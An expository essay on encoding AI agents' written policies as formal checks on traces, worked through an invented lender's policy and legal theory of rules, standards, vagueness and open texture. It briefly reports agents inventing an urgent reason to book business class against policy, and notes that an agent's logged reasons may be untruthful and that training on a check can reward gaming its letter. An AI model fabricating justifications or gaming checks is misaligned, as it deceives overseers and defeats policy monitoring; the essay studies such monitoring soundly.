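# Workflow rules for AI agents that cannot be written as formal checks on a trace

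## Written policies, traces and formal checks

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can look up a customer's record, place a phone call or issue a refund as well as write text. Companies that use agents usually give them an operating policy, a document in ordinary language about what the agent must do, what it must not do, and in what order. Researchers have begun to translate these policies into formal checks, which are programs that read the record of what an agent did and determine whether it complied. Some clauses (single requirements of any kind) are harder to translate than others. It is easy to write a program that checks "not after 9 p.m.", but hard to see what a program for "make a reasonable effort" would test. The reasons for the difficulty vary from clause to clause.

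Real policies are long and assume a human reader. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank's support desk with 698 documents, including rules on identity verification and eligibility for closing an account. The best agent tested completed about 26 percent of the tasks on a single attempt. When agents were given exactly the documents each task needed, the best score was still only about 40 percent. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, but the result helps explain why a company might want a check outside the model. A smaller observation in *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) also helps explain this. Its travel-booking manual allows business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat, and the researchers found agents inventing an urgent reason and then trying to book business class.

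### An invented lender's policy

Suppose a lender uses an agent to talk to customers who have fallen behind on their loans, and gives it eight clauses.

- C1: Verify the customer's identity before disclosing the balance.
- C2: Make no calls before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m.
- C3: Make a reasonable effort to reach the customer before closing the account.
- C4: If the customer seems vulnerable, pause collection and offer a specialist.
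- C5: State the fee before the customer agrees to a plan.
- C6: Be courteous and apply no pressure.
- C7: Do not waive a fee merely to end the conversation.
- C8: Treat customers in like circumstances alike.

Roughly speaking, a computer can check C1 and C2 but not C6, as most people would guess. The clauses in between are harder to classify. For example, C5 is about the order of two events, like C1, but is much more awkward to check.

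### What a trace records

A trace is the ordered record of one run of the agent: the messages, the tool calls with their arguments, the results that the tools returned, and the times. Checking the trace can catch errors that checking only the final answer would miss. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) ran seven models through multi-step procedures with simple arithmetic tools. One, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached the right final answer in 94 percent of runs but passed only 15 percent of the checks on the overall order of its calls. Similarly, a lender's agent might read out the correct balance but check the caller's identity only afterwards.

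Trace formats differ in what they record. Each step in AgentLTL is a tuple of the tool's name, its arguments, its result and its position in the sequence. The tuple has no field for clock time or for messages that did not pass through a tool, so anyone who needs these has to put them in a tool's arguments or results. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) treats messages, tool calls and tool results as separate events. It also records which events may have influenced which. A plain sequence is enough for one agent on one phone call, but several agents working at once do not necessarily share a single order of events.

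### Trace predicates

A trace predicate is a function, fixed in advance, that takes one trace and returns "complied" or "violated". If T is the set of all possible traces, then

```
P : T → {complied, violated}
```

Equivalently, P is the set of traces that pass. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) counts a trace as compliant if it belongs to the set of traces that the specification accepts. The idea is much older than language models. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) give the example of a system that may not write to the network after reading from a file. The corresponding set contains every trace in which no network write comes after a file read.

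The words "one trace" in the definition exclude some security policies. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, had earlier defined a security policy more broadly, as a predicate on sets of executions, so that compliance is judged for a whole system and everything it might do. For some of these policies, a system complies if and only if every execution passes a test by itself. Only these policies correspond to trace predicates, and Schneider pointed out that not all policies are of this kind.

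### The parts of a formula

A trace predicate can be any program, but researchers mostly write trace predicates as formulas in a specification language, which makes them easier to read and to compare with the original clause. One such language, AgentLTL, derives from linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about the order of events. Its formulas have three kinds of part besides the usual "not", "and" and "or".

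Atoms are the smallest true-or-false statements. `Called(t)` is true if the agent called tool t at some point. `CalledWith(t, a)` also requires particular arguments, and `CalledWithResult` requires a particular result. `Before(s, t)` is true if the first call to s came before the first call to t.

Temporal operators state where in the trace something has to hold:

- `G φ`, "always": φ holds at this position and every later one.
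- `F φ`, "eventually": φ holds at this position or some later one.
- `φ W ψ`, "weak until": φ holds at every position before the first at which ψ holds, and if ψ never holds, φ holds to the end.

The weak until operator is the usual way to express "check before you act". Anand and colleagues use it for the rule that an agent must check a trip's distance before booking it. The agent may not book the trip until it has checked the distance, and may not book it at all if the check never happens.

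Quantifiers ("for all", "there is some") range over a finite list that a small function extracts from the trace, such as every customer number in it. The evaluator substitutes each item into the formula and checks the resulting formulas one at a time.

The built-in atoms will not cover everything, so Elkoussy and Perez let users define their own, called open predicates. An open predicate is any function that takes the trace, a position and a record of run statistics, and returns true or false. Their example tests whether a number is even. The definition does not limit what the function may compute, which matters a good deal for clauses like C6.

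Open predicates are also needed to express order with temporal operators, because the built-in atoms are evaluated over the whole trace, whatever the position. For example, the rule that every search must be followed by a citation could be written as `G (Called(search) → F Called(cite))`. A trace whose only citation came before the search would pass, since `Called(cite)` is true at every position in it. To rule out such a trace, the author needs atoms whose truth depends on the event at a given position.

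### Encoding C1 and C2

Assume that the lender's agent can disclose a balance only through a tool, `send_balance`, and that a second tool, `verify_identity`, returns "match" or "no match". Two open predicates then suffice for C1. At a given position, `discloses(x)` is true if the event there is a call to `send_balance` for customer x, and `verified(x)` is true if it is a call to `verify_identity` for customer x that returned "match". With Customers as the list of customer numbers in the trace, the clause becomes

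```
C1:  for all x in Customers:  (not discloses(x)) W verified(x)
```

Without the x on both sides, verifying one customer would allow access to another customer's balance. Anand and colleagues make the same point about trips, where a distance check for Toronto to Chicago must not allow a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

C2 closely resembles a rule from a US regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which forbids debt collectors to contact a consumer at a time they know or should know is inconvenient. Under the CFPB's *§ 1006.6 Communications in connection with debt collection*, a time before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. at the consumer's location counts as inconvenient unless the collector knows otherwise. Collectors often do not know where the consumer is, and the official commentary addresses this problem. If the phone number has an Eastern area code and the home address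 is in the Pacific time zone, the collector complies by calling when the hour is acceptable in both zones, between 11 a.m. and 9 p.m. Eastern time.

Suppose the lender adopts that approach. `Zones` is the list of time zones in the customer record that the `get_customer` tool returned. The predicate `places_call` is true at a position where the agent placed a call, and `in_hours(z)` is true if the start time in that call's result, converted to zone z, falls between 8:00 and 21:00.

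```
C2:  (for all z in Zones:  G (places_call → in_hours(z)))
     and  (Called(place_call) → there is some z in Zones)
```

Without the second line, an agent that never looked up the customer would pass, because the list of zones would be empty and any statement about every member of an empty list is true. Elkoussy and Perez had the same problem with their check that every file name or identifier in an agent's answer must have appeared in some tool's output. Refusals to answer passed because they contained no identifiers.

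Here is a short trace, with times as on the clock in the lender's Eastern office.

| Position | Time | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10:40 | get_customer(17) | zones: Eastern, Pacific |
| 1 | 10:42 | place_call(17) | answered; started 10:42 |
| 2 | 10:43 | verify_identity(17, birth date) | no match |
| 3 | 10:44 | verify_identity(17, corrected birth date) | match |
| 4 | 10:45 | send_balance(17) | sent |
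| 5 | 10:46 | say("You could spread this over twelve months.") | "I can't think about that now. It's been a bad few months." |
| 6 | 10:47 | end_call(17) | ended |

For C1, the list Customers contains only 17. The predicate `verified(17)` first holds at position 3, because the attempt at position 2 returned "no match". The formula therefore requires that no disclosure occur at positions 0, 1 or 2. None occurs there, so the verdict is "complied".

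For C2, the evaluator checks the two time zones in turn. The only call is at position 1. It started at 10:42 Eastern, which is within the permitted hours. In the Pacific zone it started at 7:42, so `in_hours(Pacific)` is false at position 1, the "always" fails, and the verdict is "violated". If the lender had used only the area code to determine the time zone, the same trace would have passed.

If the events at positions 3 and 4 are swapped, the agent sends the balance after the failed verification and before the successful one, and C1 correctly returns "violated". The shortcut `Before(verify_identity, send_balance)` misses this violation because it checks only the first call to each tool, and the failed attempt at position 2 satisfies it. It can also report a violation where there is none. AgentLTL treats `Before` as false if either call is missing, so an agent whose customer never asked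 about the balance would be reported as breaking C1. Even for a clause this simple, such details determine whether the formula matches it.

A monitor can also check C1 while the agent is working and block a premature disclosure, because no later event could undo the violation. An "eventually" formula can't be found violated until the run ends, since the required event might still occur, so Elkoussy and Perez check such formulas afterwards. When their monitor blocked offending calls and warned the agent, compliance rose for five of their seven models and fell slightly for the other two.

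### When a clause can be encoded

C1 and C2 can be written as formal checks because they meet four conditions. The trace records the facts the clause depends on, a program can compute each atom from those records, one trace is enough for a verdict, and someone has settled the criterion in advance.

Whether a log contains the facts a check needs depends partly on how logging is set up. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for monitoring software, includes conventions for logging AI agents. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommend logging a tool's name, but leave its arguments and results for developers to switch on. The conventions also advise against storing messages by default, because messages are sensitive and often large. With those defaults, the lender's log would show that `verify_identity` ran, but not for whom or with what result, so C1 could not be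 checked. Developers can easily fix this by switching on the arguments and results. C7 is harder to check because the log can show that the agent waived a fee, but no setting makes it show why. A field for the reason would help only if the agent filled it in truthfully, and the travel agents' invented urgent reasons suggest that it might not. Palumbo and colleagues therefore make their guarantees conditional on the recorded facts correctly describing what happened, which they call faithful observation.

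A trace can record a fact that a program cannot detect. The customer's words at position 5 are in the trace verbatim, but a keyword search will not settle whether they come from someone who "seems vulnerable", as C4 puts it. C5 has a milder form of the same problem. Comparing two positions in a trace is trivial, but something must first recognise that one sentence stated the fee and another amounted to agreement. C1 avoids the problem only because of the assumption about `send_balance`. If the agent could mention the balance in free conversation, a program might catch "$4,310.22" but would probably miss "a bit over four thousand". Systems in use often rely on a language model for this recognition step. Anand and colleagues use one to turn natural-language tool outputs into formal events, and Palumbo and colleagues allow their rules to call a classifier. A judged atom is an atom whose truth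 value comes from a model or a person in this way, not from computation on recorded data.

Checking C8 requires more than one trace. If the agent waives a fee for customer 17 and refuses the same waiver to customer 18, whose circumstances are the same, each trace may be unobjectionable by itself, and the fault appears only when the two are compared. Clarkson and Schneider give a cleaner example, a limit on the mean response time over all of a system's runs. Whether one slow run is acceptable then depends on how fast the others were. They named such requirements hyperproperties, and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, surveys the logics since built for them. AgentLTL is not one of these, and Elkoussy and Perez list hyperproperties among the things it cannot express. So a predicate on a single trace cannot check C8, though some other kinds of formal check can.

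C3 is hard to check formally because its criterion leaves room for judgment. A single trace is enough to look at, and it can contain every call, letter and email. A program can count these and compute the gaps between them, but that doesn't settle whether three calls in a week were a reasonable effort. Lawyers would call C2 a fixed rule, because the lender settled its content before anyone made a call, and C3 a standard, because the lender left part of its content to whoever applies it.

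Even settled criteria can leave cases open, such as whether a call that runs from 8:55 to 9:10 p.m. breaks C2. The formula above checks the start time, so the call passes, but the lender's programmer made that decision because the clause doesn't cover it. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) describes how such gaps leave the coder to interpret the law. It examines a European Union regulation on drivers' hours that a digital device in the vehicle has to apply. The regulation defines "driving time" explicitly, but the term still causes problems, and calculating hours and rest periods under the regulation has led to court cases in Spain, France and Germany. A single decision about the 8:55 call settles the question for every later call, but it is much less clear what decision would do the same for "reasonable".

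### What "resists encoding" means

A function can match a supervisor's verdicts on a clause like C6. Suppose the supervisor listens to 500 recorded calls and marks each one courteous or not. A program that stores the 500 traces with their marks can reproduce the verdicts perfectly by looking them up. It takes a trace and returns a verdict, so a programmer could plug it into AgentLTL as an open predicate. The same method works for any clause and any fixed list of verdicts, so every clause would be encodable if encoding meant only matching such a list.

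The table has no verdict for call 501. To extend it, the programmer has to work out which features made the supervisor mark the calls as they did, and how those features weigh against each other in new calls. Following "be courteous" requires the same judgment. A clause resists encoding when nobody can write the function beforehand without exercising the judgment that the clause requires. A programmer can exercise it beforehand, for example by deciding that three calls on three different days are a reasonable effort. The result is a valid trace predicate, but it checks a new clause that the programmer wrote. A language model with frozen settings is also a function from traces to verdicts, and one can install it as an open predicate, but the model then does the judging each time the check runs.

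Translation errors are a separate problem. Palumbo and colleagues warn that a language model translating prose into formal rules may drop a clause, misstate a condition or add a rule that the text does not support. Anand and colleagues try to catch such errors by having one model write the formulas and another write test traces with verdicts, then revising until the two agree. They concede that agreement does not prove that the formulas capture every requirement. Someone who understands C1 can find and fix such an error in its formula. With C6 there may be no translation error to find, and its formula can give the right verdict on every test trace and still give the wrong one on the next call.

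A claim that a clause cannot be written as a formal check could be wrong. The courtesy rule for the lender's phone line, for example, would prove encodable if someone wrote a test that relied on no model or person and kept agreeing with careful supervisors on calls that were not used to build it.

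## Rules and standards in law

A legislature that wants safer roads can set a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, or it can require drivers to go at a reasonable speed. Lawyers call the first a rule and the second a standard, and they have argued about which to use since at least the nineteenth century. C2 and C3 in the lender's policy differ in the same way.

### When a requirement gets its content

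Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when they are given content. A rule has its content before people act, while a standard gets its content only afterwards, when someone applies it. Posner, in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, describes this as a division of labour between legislature and court. A legislature that enacts a rule specifies in advance whether it will penalise an action, while one that enacts a standard leaves that decision to a court. If the law sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, the court only has to find out how fast the car was going. If the law requires a "reasonable speed", the court must also decide whether the car was going too fast for the road and weather.

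The definition does not depend on how complicated a requirement is, and Kaplow treats complexity as a separate question. A tax code with hundreds of brackets and exceptions can consist almost entirely of fixed rules, while the two-word requirement "drive reasonably" is a standard. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, also measures complexity separately, by the number, variety and difficulty of the decisions a requirement calls for. A computer can apply a very long fixed rule, so length does not explain why C6 is hard to check.

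Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, compares rules and standards by what the official has to do. He borrows the term "formal realizability" from the German jurist Rudolph von Ihering for the degree to which a requirement is rule-like. At one extreme, the official looks for a list of easily distinguishable facts and, if all are present, responds in a set way. Ihering's example was deciding whether someone has legal capacity from their age alone. A trace predicate built from recorded facts closely fits this description, since its atoms are the list and its verdict is the response. At the other extreme, a standard names one of the law's own aims, such as fairness or good faith, and the official must assess the facts in light of that aim. C6 works this way, since courtesy is itself what the lender wants.

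Making a standard more specific does not turn it into a fixed rule. In Kennedy's example, reasonable care in the use of firearms is a narrower requirement than reasonable care with any dangerous object, but both are standards. Similarly, if the lender narrowed C6 to "be courteous when refusing a payment plan", the programmer still could not write it as a formal check.

### Over-inclusive and under-inclusive rules

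Fixed rules are known to get some cases wrong. Kennedy supposes that the law denies legal capacity to the young because immature people lack free will. An age of majority of 21 then denies capacity to some people who are mature enough at 19 and grants it to others who are still immature at 30. Schauer, in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, makes the same point about a minimum driving age of 16, which rests on a generalisation about age and responsible driving. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose, as when a restaurant's "no dogs" rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog. It is under-inclusive when it misses cases within its purpose, as when the same rule fails to exclude a bear.

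C2 has both faults. Its purpose is presumably to avoid disturbing people. If a nurse works nights, sleeps until mid-afternoon and has asked the lender to ring at 10 p.m., C2 forbids the call she asked for and allows one at noon that would wake her. A supervisor who reviews flagged calls can excuse the 10 p.m. call, but will probably never hear about the noon call, because nothing flags it.

Over-inclusion matters only if people follow the rule in the cases it fits badly. A waiter who lets a guide dog in because it bothers nobody is treating "no dogs" as a rule of thumb. Schauer counts the words as a rule only to the extent that the waiter takes them as a reason to refuse the dog anyway, and he calls such a generalisation entrenched. The same sentence can therefore be a rule in one restaurant, a rule of thumb in another, and something in between in a third. Nothing in the formula for C2 refers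 to disturbance, so it is as entrenched as a generalisation can be, and any flexibility has to come from the people who act on its verdicts.

### Five versions of one clause

Whether a requirement is a fixed rule or a standard is also a matter of degree. Suppose the lender wants a ninth clause about answering messages, and its staff propose five versions:

1. Be prompt.
2. Be prompt, especially with customers who face a deadline.
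3. Be prompt, and never take longer than three days.
4. Reply within 24 hours unless there is a good reason for delay.
5. Reply within 24 hours.

The table applies each version to three replies. The first took 20 hours, although the customer had written that a payment was due in four. The second took 30 hours because of a system outage. The third took 80 hours for no reason.

| Version | 20 hours, deadline in four | 30 hours, outage | 80 hours, no reason |
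|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | Open | Probably violated |
| 2 | Probably violated | Open | Probably violated |
| 3 | Open | Open | Violated |
| 4 | Complied | Open | Violated |
| 5 | Complied | Violated | Violated |

Even "be prompt" has clear cases, since nobody would call a three-week delay prompt. Version 3 is a mixture, and a program could enforce its three-day ceiling while a person judged the shorter delays. Version 4 contains a number, but "good reason" is a standard. Version 5 leaves the least to decide, though it does not settle whether an automatic acknowledgement counts as a reply, a kind of gap that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called open texture. Version 5 also gives the worst result in the first column, where it passes a reply that arrived 16 hours too late to help.

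The staff could try to fix version 5 by setting separate limits, such as four hours for customers with a deadline, 24 hours for complaints and three days for questions. Kennedy warns that multiplying rules like this creates disputes about which one applies. For example, someone would have to decide whether "Why has my fee gone up again?" is a question or a complaint.

### The argument that a formal check replaces a standard

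The distinction helps explain why a programmer who settles "reasonable effort" in advance has written a new clause. The argument is short.

1. A trace predicate fixes the verdict on every possible trace when someone writes it.
2. A standard leaves some verdicts open until someone applies it.
3. So a trace predicate put in place of a standard is a new fixed rule, not an encoding of the standard.

For example, a programmer might replace "be prompt" with a formula requiring a reply within 24 hours of every message. The formula returns "complied" for a reply sent after 20 hours and "violated" for one sent after 30. "Be prompt" didn't settle either case, so whoever chose the 24-hour limit decided both.

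*Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen, 2014) describes several cases in which the US Supreme Court adopted a standard and barred lower courts from developing subsidiary rules for applying it. The ban would make little sense if those rules merely restated the standard. In other areas of law, as Kennedy describes, courts gradually fill in a standard with narrow rules tied to particular facts, and the standard still applies wherever those rules do not. If the lender deletes "be prompt" once the formula is running, no standard remains to cover what the formula misses.

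### Does a trace predicate fix every verdict?

The first premise is close to true by definition, but some formal checks return a number, which might seem to leave room for judgment. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of formal methods for agents, describes signal temporal logic, which measures the margin by which a requirement holds or fails. For a 24-hour limit, the margin could be the hours to spare, so the 20-hour reply gets +4 and the 30-hour reply gets −6. Elkoussy and Perez give each constraint a weight and compute a compliance score by subtracting the violated constraints' share of the total weight from 1. If the lender gives C1 a weight of 3 and C2 a weight of 1, a trace that satisfies C1 and violates C2 scores 0.75.

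These numbers allow for degrees of compliance, but whoever writes the check chooses the measure and the weights in advance, so the score of every possible trace is as fixed as a verdict would be. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that the formalism does not supply the weights.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* also points out that standard temporal logics treat a system as either satisfying a property or not, while the safety of a language-model agent is a matter of probability. This is a real limitation for predicting how an agent will behave. It doesn't affect the premise, because the formula still gives a fixed result for each trace, even if we don't know which trace the agent will produce.

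The premise does fail for a formula that contains a judged atom answered by a person, because the person's future verdicts are not yet fixed. Such a formula is not a trace predicate in the strict sense. By contrast, installing a language model with frozen settings and no randomness fixes every verdict, although nobody knows what most of them are.

### Are a standard's verdicts already settled?

The second premise is easier to doubt. Suppose a competent supervisor would reach a definite verdict on any call she heard. The set of traces she would pass is then a trace predicate, even though nobody has written it down. On this view, "be prompt" already determined whether each call complied, and the programmer's job is to discover a function that already exists.

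The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held a strong view of this kind, that even hard cases have a single right answer. But as Muchmore notes, Dworkin did not claim that human judges can know when they have found it. Only an idealised judge, whom he called Hercules, could do that, and the lender has no such judge. The premise can therefore be weakened to say that when someone writes a standard, nobody can state all its verdicts. This weaker premise holds even if "prompt" has an exact boundary that nobody can know. It still supports most of the conclusion, because a programmer who picks 24 hours is making a choice rather than copying a known answer. It does leave open that a formula might match the right answers by luck, in which case it would be an encoding that nobody could recognise as one.

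A different version of the objection is that the supervisor's training and temperament may already determine what she would decide, even if there is no right answer. But another supervisor might decide differently, and a predicate that reproduced the first supervisor's decisions would then encode her training and temperament as well as the clause.

In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictitious car accident case in which they had to determine which state's law applied. Some judges worked under a traditional rule, which selects the law of the place where the accident happened. Others worked under a standard, which selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experiment found at best weak evidence that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. According to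 the journal version, Klerman and Spamann (2024), judges working under the rule followed it about 77 percent of the time. In a summary for a legal blog, Spamann and Klerman (2023) add that judges assigned the standard tended to decide by the traditional rule.

The result suggests that verdicts depend on the judge as well as the law, but it supports the second premise less than it seems to. Judges disagreed even under the rule, whose content was settled, so some of them must have made mistakes. Disagreement about a standard could also include mistakes, and counting split verdicts can't distinguish these from cases the standard didn't settle.

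AI models can be far more consistent than people. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on a 2026 lecture in which Posner described another test, on choosing between states' laws. Human judges answered inconsistently and sometimes made errors, while the AI models applied the governing rules with complete consistency and no mistakes. However, one model's consistency does not establish what a standard requires, because other models may apply the standard differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had five models apply 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, and warns that models may diverge even when a rule is clearly written. If two models each apply "be courteous" consistently but differently, the lender settles the disputed calls when it chooses which model to install.

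What satisfies a standard can also change over time. Sending three letters might once have been a reasonable effort to reach a customer, but might not be enough when everyone expects a text message. A trace predicate must return the same result for the same trace. If the trace records the date, the predicate can apply different criteria at different times, but the programmer would still need to know today what people will expect in ten years.

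### Is a close match good enough?

A programmer might accept all this and still argue that a formula encodes the clause if it agrees with supervisors on 98 calls out of 100. The formula for C2 also required a decision that the clause did not make, about calls that begin before 9 p.m. and end after it, yet few people would say that it checks a different clause. This objection is partly right. Almost every formal check adds something to the text, and the amount varies along the same scale as the five versions above. The programmer settles a few odd cases for "reply within 24 hours", but nearly everything between an hour and a week for "be prompt".

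The formula can also combine many factors. Raban (2010), in *The Fallacy of Legal Certainty*, compares standards such as negligence to psychiatric diagnoses that require, say, eight of fifteen symptoms of varying importance. He says one could presumably reduce a standard to a test with many weighted factors, though with considerable difficulty and room for error. He adds that such a test would be as different from a clear legal rule as the standard it replaced. By Kaplow's criterion it would still be a fixed rule, because someone sets the weights beforehand, but it could fit much better than a single cutoff. The main difficulty is that the presence of one factor can change the importance of the others. A program can represent these interactions easily if someone can specify them.

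A high rate of agreement can also mislead. Most messages to a lender are routine, so a formula can agree with supervisors on 98 percent of them and still fail on the unusual ones, which are the reason the lender wanted a standard. Agreement on past traces also may not last if developers train the agent on the check. Elkoussy and Perez used their compliance score as part of a training reward, and the trained model's compliance on unfamiliar procedures rose by 17.5 percentage points. That is a good result if the score measures what the developers want. But if the check rewards any reply within 24 hours, a reply at hour 23 earns as much as one at hour 2, even when the customer's payment is due in four hours.

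Whether a supervisor can overrule the formula seems more important than the exact percentage. If so, the formula is a rule of thumb in Schauer's sense, and the lender's policy is still "be prompt". If the formula's result stands, perhaps because it goes straight into a report that nobody reviews, the policy is now the 24-hour rule. At 98 percent agreement, the change may do little harm, and the lender might reasonably accept it.

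### Are fixed rules more predictable?

One reason to accept a fixed rule is predictability. Shiffrin (2010), in *Inducing Moral Deliberation*, disputes the conventional view that rules offer clarity and certainty, while standards offer flexibility but give people less notice of what the law requires. Posner, following Kaplow, finds it plausible that people can learn a rule more easily than a standard, because they can look it up without studying how courts have decided earlier cases.

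Raban argues that this view confuses two kinds of prediction. Lawyers predict how a rule applies to facts they already know, while everyone else wants to predict the consequences of what they do. He discusses a Michigan statute under which people suing an insurer could not recover losses from more than a year before the lawsuit. One insurer corresponded with a customer for two years before finally refusing his claim. The customer sued, and in 2005 the state's supreme court applied the statute's clear words and limited him to losses from the year before he sued. A lawyer could easily have predicted this ruling, but to recover all his losses, the customer would have had to sue before he knew he had a reason to.

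Raban argues that standards do better in such cases because they copy the social and commercial norms on which people already base their expectations. He gives the example of a contractor who agreed to pay for property damage caused while replacing a steam turbine's cover, and then damaged the turbine. The contractor offered evidence that both sides had meant only other people's property. California's supreme court was willing to hear it, under a standard that admits such evidence if the contract's words can reasonably have the meaning claimed.

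Defenders of fixed rules can reply that these are isolated cases, and that people's predictions are right more often overall when rules are clear. Raban answers that most people do not look up the law before they act, and that the defenders would have to show that judges usually get it wrong when they depart from the literal text. Defenders can also reply that his examples are just badly designed rules, to which Raban answers that no good rule exists for some subjects. For example, courts have accepted that no legislature could list every unfair business practice, since people would keep inventing new ones. These answers have some force, but Raban supports them with cases and not measurements, so we still don't know how often rules and standards each surprise people.

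A better reply uses Muchmore's distinction between uncertainty about what the law is, about the facts, and about how a decision-maker will apply the law to the facts. A fixed rule does little for someone like Raban's insurance customer, who presumably did not know the statute and could not have known that the insurer would refuse him two years later. The lender's agent is in a much better position because it can run the formula for C2 on a proposed call before placing it. The program will also give the same answer every time, whereas Klerman and Spamann's judges did not, even with a clear rule.

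The fixed rule is therefore more predictable for the lender and its agent, but the lender's customers are closer to Raban's. The nurse, for example, has never read C2 and knows only that she asked for a call at ten and didn't get one.

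## Open texture, vagueness and ambiguity

The lender can rely on the formula for C2 only because a programmer has already decided what counts as a call and when it starts. Almost every written clause needs some decisions like these, even one that looks like a fixed rule. The clause may have two readings, it may have borderline cases, or a case may arise that nobody had in mind when writing it. Philosophers call these problems ambiguity, vagueness and open texture, respectively. The differences matter to a programmer because a decision that removes one problem can leave the other two.

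The phrase "original or unused condition" in Amazon's returns policy is open-textured, vague and ambiguous. Customers may return most products within 30 days if the products remain in that condition. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on unclear phrases from this policy. In one of its invented cases, a customer has opened a pair of headphones, tested them for about two hours, kept all the packaging and caused no damage or wear. It is unclear whether the headphones are still in unused condition.

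### Ambiguity

"Unused condition" could mean that nobody has used the item, or that the item is in the same condition as one that nobody has used. The headphones fail on the first reading and pass on the second. If the customer had crushed them under a suitcase before opening the box, the results would be reversed. Each reading gives a definite answer in both cases, so Amazon could remove the ambiguity by choosing one reading and writing it into the policy.

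Ambiguity can also come from the way words combine. "Original or unused" might be two names for one condition, or it might offer the customer a choice. The difference would matter for a laptop sold second-hand with a scratch, because it can be returned in its original condition but not in an unused one. Words like "or" can also cause errors when rules are translated into formal logic. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) had language models turn part of an Australian telecoms code into formal rules. One of the subtler errors was to join conditions with "and" where the code meant "or".

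C1 is also ambiguous, although its formula in the first section doesn't show this. "Verify the customer's identity before disclosing the balance" could mean that one verification covers every later disclosure, or that each disclosure needs its own. The formula expresses only the first reading. The second requires one more temporal operator, `N φ` ("next"), which is true if φ holds at the following position or if the trace has ended.

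```
C1, strict:  for all x in Customers:
               ((not discloses(x)) W verified(x))
               and  G (discloses(x) → N ((not discloses(x)) W verified(x)))
```

If the agent verifies customer 17 once and then sends the balance twice, the original formula returns "complied" and the strict one returns "violated". The lender might want the strict formula if customers often hand the phone to someone else. Both are easy to compute, so the only hard part is noticing the choice between them.

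The choice of reading can change a measured result substantially. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested an agent on simulated airline bookings under a policy that requires the customer's explicit confirmation before the agent changes anything. The policy can be read in two ways when, for example, the agent announces three changes and the customer says yes once. If the policy is read as requiring a separate yes for each change, 66.3 percent of the agent's 353 changes broke it. If one yes covers everything the agent announced, 36.8 percent did. In a simulated shop, the figures were 30.8 and 13.6 percent. The transcripts and the other clauses that the researchers checked were the same under both readings.

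Yu and colleagues found the problem when they had a second language model review 160 of these calls. Its verdicts differed from those of their checking program on 77. The model had made factual errors in 30 of these cases, but another 43 were differences of interpretation, including 24 about whether one confirmation could cover several changes.

They think the policy's wording favours the stricter reading, but they sensibly report both, so readers can see which conclusions depend on the choice. The main result doesn't depend on it, since a program that blocked forbidden calls cut the airline rate to 2.6 percent on either reading. A smaller result does. In the shop, the share of runs that finished the task without any violation rose by 6.8 percentage points on the strict reading but by only 0.7 points on the loose one, a rise that could easily be chance.

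### Vagueness

If Amazon chooses the reading on which nobody may have used the item, someone still has to decide how much handling counts as use. Opening the box presumably doesn't, and wearing the headphones every day for a month clearly does, but there is no point between ten seconds and a month at which everyone would agree that use begins. The other reading has the same problem, because scratches also come in all sizes.

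Bertrand Russell pointed out that nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, yet some men are clearly bald and others clearly are not. A vague word can therefore still have many easy cases. Vagueness is also usually predictable. Anyone who writes a rule that drivers must use their lights after dark can foresee arguments about dusk.

Amazon could deal with the vagueness by setting a threshold, such as counting headphones as used after 15 minutes of operation. This part of the clause would then be a fixed rule. It would misclassify some pairs, accepting one that someone wore for 14 minutes in a sauna and rejecting one that played quietly on a desk for 16. But it would settle borderline cases, and a program could apply it if the headphones recorded their operating time.

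Some clauses leave more cases to be settled by drawing a line than others. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, describes some legal language as so vague that it may have no clear cases. One of his examples is a Montana law that told drivers only to be "reasonable" and "prudent". This seems a little too strong, at least for driving, since driving past a school at 150 miles an hour is neither reasonable nor prudent. Hart (1961), in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, holds that even very general standards have some indisputable examples, though he says these are extreme cases that rarely come up.

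### Waismann's open texture

Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in 1945. He had belonged to the Vienna Circle, whose members held that the meaning of a statement is the method of verifying it, but he thought this could not be right for ordinary statements about the world. To verify that there is a cat next door, you might look at it, touch it and listen for a purr. But if the creature later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, our use of the word "cat" would not settle whether it was still a cat or a member of some new species. We could never list all such surprises in advance, so no set of checks would verify the statement conclusively. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin gave a similar example of a goldfinch that meets every known criterion for being a goldfinch and then explodes.

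Waismann called open texture "something like possibility of vagueness", which *Closing In on Open Texture* (Thornton, 2023) shortens to "possible vagueness". "Goldfinch" could be precise for every bird anyone has ever seen and still not settle whether a bird found tomorrow is a goldfinch, so it is not vague in the way that "bald" is. Ben-Yami, who traces the idea back to Wittgenstein, objects that open texture is not the possibility of vagueness, and that Waismann seems to assume that only definitions can draw boundaries. This objection affects how to describe open texture more than whether a definition can leave a new case unsettled.

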